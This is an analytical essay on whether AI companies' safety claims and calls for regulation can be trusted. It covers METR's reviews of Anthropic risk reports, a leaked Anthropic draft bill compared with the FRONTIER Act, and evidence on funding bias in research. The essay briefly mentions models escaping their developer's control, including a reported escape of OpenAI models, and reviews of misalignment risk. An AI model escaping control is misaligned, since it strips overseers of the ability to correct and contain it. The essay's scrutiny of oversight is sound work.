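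Anthropic's explanation is also a good argument for legislation. If a company won't pause unless its competitors do, a rule that binds all of them removes the problem, at least among companies the rule can reach. Anthropic says it wants government action, so anyone who cites its policy as a reason not to legislate has to disagree with Anthropic about what the policy can achieve.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. This makes some sense, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, another company prevents little harm by refusing to give it.

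But several labs have reserved the same freedom. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets it justify releasing a model because it adds little risk beyond that of competitors' existing models, and Anthropic's policy had a comparable clause before version 3. If five labs each release a model that adds 5% to the existing risk, and each release becomes the baseline for the next, the total risk rises by about 28%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Both concerns are reasonable, and a company can't resolve them by rewriting its own policy.

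OpenAI's revisions also removed a provision unrelated to competition, a program for finding new categories of risk. OpenAI had included it in an early version of the framework on the grounds that its list of categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive." By the time of SaferAI's evaluation, none of the twelve companies had a firm commitment to look for new categories of risk.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

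Outsiders have been able to check Anthropic's risk reports, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done most of the checking. In May 2026, METR reviewed the February report's section on AI automating AI research (METR 2026). It agreed that the risk was low but found the evidence inadequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so the review had some effect.

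Anthropic had a lot of control over early reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But when a company can veto reviews, readers who see only favorable ones can't know whether there were unfavorable ones.

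METR had much better access when it returned to the question of AI research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also read the private version of the August report.

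In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

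The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at twofold acceleration. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a company document from July sets it at the point where Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. METR's reviewers concluded in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the August report had understated the acceleration. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

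Anthropic's public statement may still have been true. METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would put AI's contribution nearer 1.8 times. The August report therefore looks more like a selective statement than a lie. The public would not have known that Anthropic thought it might be past the threshold if nobody had been able to compare the two versions.

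Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, the company said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

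Readers still can't check most of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is an ethical argument for less oversight, and it may well be right, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could make an already dangerous race worse. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the cofounder in charge of the scaling policy, acknowledged both the commercial sensitivity and the loss to readers.

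However, a company can keep information secret from competitors and still share it with the government. The FDA, for example, reads companies' confidential applications without publishing them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions as a condition of it, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. METR could only ask for information, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

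### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

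The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. Someone whose job includes talking to METR can still reveal information the company was entitled to withhold, and a company can enforce a legitimate rule in a way that frightens everyone else who deals with evaluators. An outsider couldn't decide between the accounts without seeing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed.

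SaferAI's evaluation had already scored OpenAI 25% for protecting staff who raise concerns, because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect people from retaliation. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90%. OpenAI's published framework therefore gave employees little to rely on in a dispute like this one, though the scores don't explain why OpenAI fired anyone. A company that polices itself can decide what evidence outsiders see unless a court orders it to produce more.

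### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed new voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

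Auditors would fill a gap. In SaferAI's evaluation, none of these six companies scored above 25% on internal audits, and OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero. Anthropic had promised outside reviews about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether the procedures worked. The accord also improves on the 2023 commitments, which nobody had the job of checking.

The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Until then, an auditor can mostly check whether a company follows rules it wrote for itself. A voluntary accord also carries no legal penalty for a company that fails its audit.

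For now the accord supplements state law, since SB 53 still applies, but there is no national frontier safety law. The accord would become a substitute for law if Congress treated it as a reason to block state laws without passing an equivalent, much as OpenAI proposed in March 2025. Legislators could instead treat it as a set of promises that lasts until regulation arrives, as the companies agreed to treat the 2023 commitments. They could use the auditors' first findings to decide what that regulation should require.

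## Is a company's call for regulation any more trustworthy?

A company can ask for regulation in general without losing anything, because the burden depends on what the law requires. Such a request can still sound credible, since a company that asks for binding rules on itself seems to be speaking against its own interest, and that usually makes a speaker more believable. Anthropic made such a request in June 2026, when it published proposals called the Advanced AI Framework. Quartz (2026) quotes its call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI."

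In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which let outsiders compare the company's call for regulation with a proposed text. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page document with an editing date of September 29, an empty findings section, and no mention of Anthropic. In a statement in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the company confirmed that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework."

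### What the draft would do

The draft would put the Commerce Department in charge of regulating frontier models. Developers would publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days.

Under the bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only in narrow circumstances. There would have to be a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court in Washington to issue the order, which could suspend the model for 45 days at first.

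The main alternative in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 and developed from the draft they had released in June. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) analyzes their bill in detail.

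| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train a covered model | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | The Secretary of Commerce, on a written finding | Nobody |
| Risk that justifies blocking | Foreseeable and imminent: over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Imminent, with nearly the same figures | None |
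| Length of a blocking order | 45 days at first | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None |
| Outside evaluators | Certify themselves; the lab may pay them | Need a license to assess the largest labs | Not required |
| State frontier laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports; bars states from suspending models | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | One of the laws that both bills would override |
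| Penalties | Blank or in brackets | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying a blocking order | Up to $1 million |

The much-criticized threshold for blocking a model is nearly the same in both bills. Anthropic took it from California law, where it defines the catastrophes that companies must plan for. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also requires the risk to be imminent, which it defines as "present or impending." The July attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion in damage, so the harm would not have met either bill's threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' escape within 72 hours.

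The two bills also have similar preemption provisions, but only the FRONTIER Act specifies penalties. Both would override the disclosure, auditing and reporting rules in SB 53 and in comparable laws in New York and Illinois, while leaving states free to protect children, for example. This wouldn't necessarily reduce safety, because federal penalties could be higher. The state laws cap a company's total liability at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, which covers the June draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms that the later bill allows up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. The bill also lets state attorneys general help enforce it. Anthropic's draft left its penalties open, so the congressional offices that received it could not tell whether its enforcement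 would be stronger than the states'.

### Would a dangerous model be harder to stop?

The two bills differ most in who has to act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can order a model suspended, and the developer then gets an expedited hearing in which the government bears the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use while Commerce made its case to the court.

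That case would be hard to make. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Courts often accept an agency's technical judgment if it is reasonable. Here a judge would have to decide from scratch whether, say, a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the witnesses who knew the model best would mostly work for its developer.

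The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry," objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The imbalance is real but probably smaller than it sounds, because a judge would reach that step only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and would be unlikely to ignore that risk.

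The word "imminent" may matter more. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of enabling a $100 billion cyberattack in the next 45 days, and suspending it for that time would cost its developer and users $2 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a regulator comparing the two figures would suspend the model. But a judge might reasonably conclude that an attack with a 5% chance of happening isn't imminent. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, although its Secretary could at least act before the argument over the word began.

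Hashim makes a stronger claim, that Anthropic's bill arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That depends on what the government can do today. No federal statute was written for the purpose, but in June 2026 the government imposed unprecedented export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Egan, 2026, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats the episode as proof that the government can already take a model down first and argue later, though in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with American allies.

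It is unclear whether the draft would take that option away. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. Both can be right if the bar covers only orders based on catastrophic risk and export controls fall outside it. A developer facing an export control would probably argue that it amounted to a suspension. The FRONTIER Act offers a much more usable power but creates a similar problem, because it makes the Secretary's order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

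The critics have a stronger case about the states. Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. Calvin thinks the bill "likely" makes it harder for a court to block a frontier model than it is under existing law. It is unclear how readily a state court would grant such an order now, since SB 53 doesn't provide for one and a plaintiff would have to rely on more general law. But the draft would rule out such orders and override any state law written to create a clearer power. People harmed by a model could still sue afterward, but that would do little to prevent the harm.

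So the claim holds for state courts and may or may not hold for federal export controls. But the draft adds a lawful federal procedure where none exists. If the government would otherwise hesitate to stretch export law, even a demanding procedure could let it stop a dangerous model sooner.

### Evaluators and fixed rules

Any attempt to block a model would depend on somebody discovering the danger. Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk, and Mowshowitz points out that the government's only source inside the lab would probably be an evaluator the lab had chosen.

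The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessment can have fewer conflicts of interest than internal review, but that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own competence. The lab could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

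That condition prevents only the most direct kind of bribe. A lab that needed an evaluation every 180 days would buy about ten in five years. An evaluator who reported a serious problem in the first would still collect that fee, but might lose the next nine. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price."

The FRONTIER Act also has the largest labs hire their own evaluators, so labs pay their evaluators under both bills. But the FRONTIER Act requires those evaluators to hold a federal license, which they could presumably lose, and has the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the auditing industry is still independent of the labs. These safeguards are incomplete. The Canary Institute finds that only the evaluators of the very largest developers, roughly five companies, would have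 to refer an imminent risk to Commerce, and that the Secretary would not have to act on it. The bill also gives Commerce no power to demand documents and no money for the work.

Anthropic's draft would be harder to fix. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and only Congress could strengthen the rules because the bill would override state laws on the same subjects. Anthropic's own trouble with outdated safety tests is a good reason to let an agency update them. A law that contains neither the tests nor a way to add them lets the labs and the evaluators they hire choose which tests to use.

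The draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim praises its provisions on companies' security and prefers how it handles models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Its computing threshold is also ten times lower, so it would cover smaller training runs, which could matter if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

### Anthropic's explanation

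Cimino defended the draft in a public statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces with rebuttals. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see what the Advanced AI Framework might look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of them. He said it didn't include everything the company would like to see in law. In particular, Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn Amodei's recent ideas about slowing AI development into legislation.

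Cimino repeated that Congress should preempt state safety laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard. He also gave a political reason for including preemption, saying that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. He may be right. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also combined a federal standard with preemption, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill partly as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

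But the explanation doesn't show that Anthropic's draft met the company's own condition. In June, Anthropic wanted state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its framework. It is doubtful that a bill with self-certified evaluators and unspecified penalties meets that standard, even though it would require more outside testing than SB 53 does. Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised a revision that would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models.

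He argued that the power to block a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replies that under workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. A frontier model could also do irreversible damage, which makes waiting for a full argument riskier than with an ordinary workplace hazard.

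Hashim attributes the emphasis on courts to fear, describing the bill as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch." That fear is well grounded. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic's model Claude from its supply chain after the company refused to relax contractual limits on the model's use. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the exclusion was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and was not based on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

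A month later, a second court, the D.C. Circuit, took a different view of the government's power in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The ruling came four days before the date on the draft bill, and one of the three judges dissented. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts it among the rulings that favored the executive and thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

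A company with this history could sincerely believe that officials would misuse a power to switch off its models. The FRONTIER Act gives this worry some support, since the official who would run the system has no fixed term and needs no Senate confirmation. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want protection. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted in June that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a sudden suspension would be especially costly then. Both motives lead to the same provision, so the provision doesn't show which one produced it.

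Fear of arbitrary officials is a good reason for the draft to involve a judge, although the judge could review an order within days of its taking effect. It is a weaker reason for the draft to let evaluators certify themselves. Officials might favor friendly evaluators when granting licenses, but Congress could write the licensing criteria into law and let rejected applicants appeal.

On December 7, Amodei said he had not read the document, that his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete text, and that the preemption language was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's position had not changed and that he would join the company's lobbying himself. The article mentions no replacement text.

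Amodei's account fits awkwardly with the October statement that the bill represented the company's framework. It may still be true, since chief executives don't read everything their staff send to Congress. If so, his sincerity was a poor guide to the draft, and someone who rightly trusted him would still have been wrong to assume that Anthropic's bill would be strict.

### The opposite accusation

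Safety advocates accused Anthropic of asking for too little regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, thinks it asks for too much. Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei outlined legislation that went well beyond the leaked draft. It included:

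- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing;
- evaluators working inside the labs;
- government power to block risky training, as well as the release of a finished model;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture." The charge is premature because Congress has not passed the plan, so no capture has happened yet. But Sacks could be right that such a law would serve the companies that asked for it. EconoTimes reports his concern that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily.

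The simplest way regulation can help a large company against its competitors is through fixed costs. Suppose a law requires testing, security and legal work that costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, 4% for one that takes in $500 million and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. The largest company may still gain overall if the cost drives a competitor away.

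A law can also require other companies to adopt what an established company already does. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier labs already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills and international approaches share the bill's focus on publishing safety frameworks. A company that has already written one has less to do than a newcomer, but it loses the freedom to abandon the practice, as several labs have done with parts of their frameworks.

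Open-weight developers would face a different disadvantage, because they could not fully obey an order to suspend a model that people had already downloaded. Some social media users suspect that Anthropic's regulatory strategy would disadvantage open-source competitors, and a blocking power would probably do so even if nobody intended it. But the difficulty of withdrawing an open model after release is also a reason to check it carefully beforehand, so the disadvantage doesn't show that the rule is a pretext.

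Anthropic's record only partly supports the idea that it wants to burden small rivals. It praised SB 53 for exempting startups and smaller developers that "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens," an exemption that a company with that aim would oppose. Its own draft includes a $500 million revenue test. Its most direct competitors, such as OpenAI and Google, are far too large to be exempt from any of these laws.

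The draft's low computing threshold is the best evidence for Sacks. A developer whose training run used a fifth of the computing threshold in California's SB 53 would be exempt from that law and the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic's bill would cover it. How much this would hurt the developer depends on which duties apply below the revenue test. On the other hand, lenient evaluators would charge less, which would help small companies most. A company trying to crush startups would therefore have left out the provision that angered safety advocates.

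The proposed wait before using a stronger model could also help or hurt Anthropic, depending on whether its competitors must wait too. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of another American lab, and each must wait 90 days before using its new model to build the next. Anthropic finishes its model in January and waits until April. The other lab finishes in April and waits until July. Anthropic keeps its three-month lead in a slower and probably cheaper race. But a Chinese lab that was also three months behind, and had no such rule, could start using its equivalent model in April, which would erase Anthropic's lead over that lab.

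According to EconoTimes' coverage in December, Amodei opposed a unilateral pause by the industry but called a temporary halt worth considering if other major countries joined. A halt would slow the leading developers first, whereas a company seeking only to protect its position would prefer a rule that slowed its competitors more than itself. Amodei's position would protect Anthropic from foreign competitors, but someone who cared only about safety would also recommend it if they thought a halt in one country would fail.

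The support of Altman, Hassabis and Musk is less reassuring than it looks, because all three would benefit from spending less to keep up with one another. These rivals may agree on the danger because they see the same evidence, but competition authorities worry about this shared interest when the leading companies in an industry agree to slow down. The three men's agreement would be more informative if they also supported a rule that cost some of them much more than others.

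Influence over legislation doesn't show whether a company's call for regulation is trustworthy either. In July 2026, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. That suggests the company has considerable power in Congress, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted stricter or looser rules. Internal messages showing that staff had chosen a threshold because of the competitors it would cover would be much better evidence of regulatory capture, as would a pattern of dropping a proposal whenever it began to apply to Anthropic.

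Some of the best evidence about the leaked draft came from critics who had reasons to favor it. Alex Bores, whom Hashim cites among them, had just run for Congress with heavy support from Public First, to which Amodei had donated. Sacks has the opposite incentive, since venture capitalists generally gain when startups have fewer costs. His argument about small companies should be judged the same way as Anthropic's argument about arbitrary officials, because either could be both correct and useful to whoever makes it.

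A company's call for more regulation therefore proves neither sincerity nor a plot against competitors. Anthropic's public request in June and its draft in September would have had quite different effects. People could see this only by reading who could block a model, who chose the evaluators and what the states would lose. Amodei's November plan is still an outline, and its effect on Anthropic will depend on details such as whether officials can stop a training run before going to court, who hires the evaluators inside the labs, and whether the 60-to-90-day wait covers models that a company never releases.

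## Does a financial interest make a claim less likely to be true?

Anyone can read a draft bill and work out whom it would help, but claims that a product is safe or effective are harder to check because they often rest on studies that the product's maker paid for. Medicine has the best evidence on how much the source of funding matters, because most reports of clinical trials state who funded them, so researchers can compare company-funded trials with the rest.

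### What company funding does to medical research

Cochrane is a network that reviews medical evidence. In 2017, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that had compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together they covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. A ratio above 1 in this table means that the description fits company-funded studies more often than others:

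| Description of the study | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Its overall conclusion favored the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Its results on harms favored the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Its conclusion agreed with its results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of independent studies find that a product works, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64% of company-funded studies would find the same. If funding caused the whole difference, it would account for roughly a fifth of the companies' favorable results. That is a serious distortion, but rejecting every company-funded success would mostly mean rejecting results that independent researchers would also have found. The figure for harms, which matters for claims about safety, is too uncertain to support any conclusion.

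Cochrane's reviewers also found that company-funded studies were no worse than others at randomizing patients, keeping track of them or reporting the outcomes they had measured, and were better at concealing who received which treatment. A reader who checked a company's trial against a standard checklist would therefore probably not find what caused the difference.

Company-funded trials might also favor the company's drug because companies pay mainly for trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work, or because they test their drugs against weak competitors. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that drug companies do both. To remove these effects, Oostrom compared trials that tested exactly the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole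 funder of fourteen trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of these, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

Overall, drugs looked 49% more effective in trials that involved their makers. The trials were similar in length, dosage and patients regardless of who paid for them. Most of the gap arose because companies' trials were more likely to be published when the company's drug did well. Each published trial could therefore be honest and well run even though the published trials together misled doctors. The gap shrank after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance in 2005, which makes it harder to hide a failed trial.

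Selective publication may not be the only cause of the bias. An article in ProMarket reports that the bias is larger for drugs with distinctive side effects, which help doctors guess who is taking the sponsor's drug. If so, some of the bias comes from the doctors running the trial, and a trial can be biased even if its design hides who gets which drug.

### Tools that make predictions

Most AI products classify or predict things, so research on forms for predicting violence is a closer parallel than drug trials. Psychiatric hospitals and prisons use these forms to estimate whether someone will offend, and the designers can earn money from manuals, training and work as expert witnesses. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) collected 83 studies of nine of these forms, covering 30,165 people.

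The diagnostic odds ratio measures how accurately a tool predicts who will offend. It is the odds that the tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. The ratio was 6.22 in studies that one of the tool's designers helped write and 3.08 in the others. If a tool flags half of the people who don't offend, a ratio of 6.22 means it flags 86% of those who do, and a ratio of 3.08 means it flags 75%.

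Designers supplied only 12 of the 104 samples, and they may have done better partly because they knew how to use their own tools. An earlier review found no such gap, but its authors had helped design two of the tools and, according to Singh and colleagues, reported no statistical tests to support their conclusion.

However, excluding interested researchers can remove the only evidence available. The review *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* left designers' own studies out of its main analysis to reduce bias. That left the analysis with no evidence on two of the tools, because only their developers had tested them.

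### What we know about AI research

The evidence about AI research is much weaker. It mostly concerns who pays researchers and what they study, rather than whether the money changes what they find.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954 tobacco companies promised in newspaper advertisements to cooperate with the people who protect public health, although they privately accepted the evidence that smoking caused cancer. They then set up a research council that gave most of its money to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. Lawsuits eventually exposed the companies' motives.

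Abdalla and Abdalla have no comparable set of documents from technology companies, and they don't claim that these companies set out to influence academics. They looked at the funding of computer scientists at four leading universities. Among the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had received money from a large technology company. The share was the same among AI researchers in general (48 of 83), so the companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists.

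The tobacco comparison is weaker evidence than it might appear. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that it is imperfect and that they chose it partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. That reaction may lead academics to take the problem seriously, but it isn't evidence of how often company-funded AI research is wrong.

Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that the industry's share of AI papers grew from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) warns that researchers who study how computers process language depend on companies for data and computing power, which makes universities vulnerable.

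Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied a neighboring field that involves some of the same companies. They examined 295 papers in leading journals. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the papers disclosed any link with industry.

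Papers with such ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the platforms' own dynamics. This imbalance could shift attention from the companies' products to their users even if every finding is correct. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the money changed researchers' interests or the companies chose researchers who already had them.

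None of these studies compares funded and independent tests of the same AI system, as Oostrom did for drugs, so they can't show whether funding affects AI test results as much as it affects drug trial results. Some effect seems likely, because AI companies can also choose which tests to publish, and outside medicine they rarely have to register those tests first.

### Cheap talk, proof and costly promises

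In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener can't check. They showed that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can credibly report only a rough range, and that the listener learns more when their interests are closer.

An example based on their model shows why. Suppose a company knows its product's safety score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A regulator wants to give the company an amount of freedom that matches the score, and the company wants 10 points more than that. The regulator can't believe an exact figure, because the company would inflate it. But the company can credibly say whether the score is above or below 30:

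- If the company says "below," the regulator expects a score of 15 on average and allows 15.
- If it says "above," the regulator allows 65.
- A company whose score is exactly 30 wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it doesn't mind which it gets.
- A company with a lower score prefers 15 and a company with a higher score prefers 65, so both tell the truth.

If the company wanted only 2 extra points, it could credibly distinguish five levels of safety. If it wanted 25 or more, the regulator would learn nothing from what it said. The regulator isn't fooled in any of these cases, but a company with an excellent product can't prove it by talking.

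Listeners can learn more when speakers can withhold facts but can't lie about them. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated listener who knows enough about the subject and about what the speaker wants may then learn everything from a single interested party. The listener does this by assuming the worst about anything missing. For example, the company with the best test results publishes them to avoid that assumption. The listener then thinks less of the companies that haven't published, so the next best publishes too, and so on down to the worst.

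Listeners who know less need competing advocates, who help most when their interests are strongly opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that, under this condition, somebody wants the truth known, whatever it is. In the dispute over medical AI, companies have reason to publicize cases where doctors made the AI's decisions worse, and medical associations have reason to publicize cases where doctors caught its errors. But neither side gains much by publicizing a disease that doctors and AI both miss.

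A listener who assumes the worst when a company withholds information can also be wrong, because the company may have another reason for its silence. That assumption would have been wrong for most of the crash descriptions that Tesla redacted.

A company can also persuade people with a costly signal, an action that would cost it more if its claim were false. Suppose a license is worth $10 million to a company, and the company promises to pay $1 million for every injury its product causes. It can afford that promise if it expects two injuries, but if it expects twenty, it would pay out $20 million, more than the license is worth. An expensive advertising campaign is less persuasive because it costs the same whether or not the product is safe. A company that asks lawmakers to cap its damages gives up a good way of showing that it trusts its product.

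Even a costly promise shows only what the company's managers believe, and they might be wrong. The promise is also worth little if the company would go bankrupt before paying.

### How much should a claim change our minds?

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should change a listener's belief in a claim. The listener divides the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false, then multiplies the original odds by the result.

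Take a listener who thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The independent trial in this table has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of confirming that a safe product is safe, and a 5% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe one:

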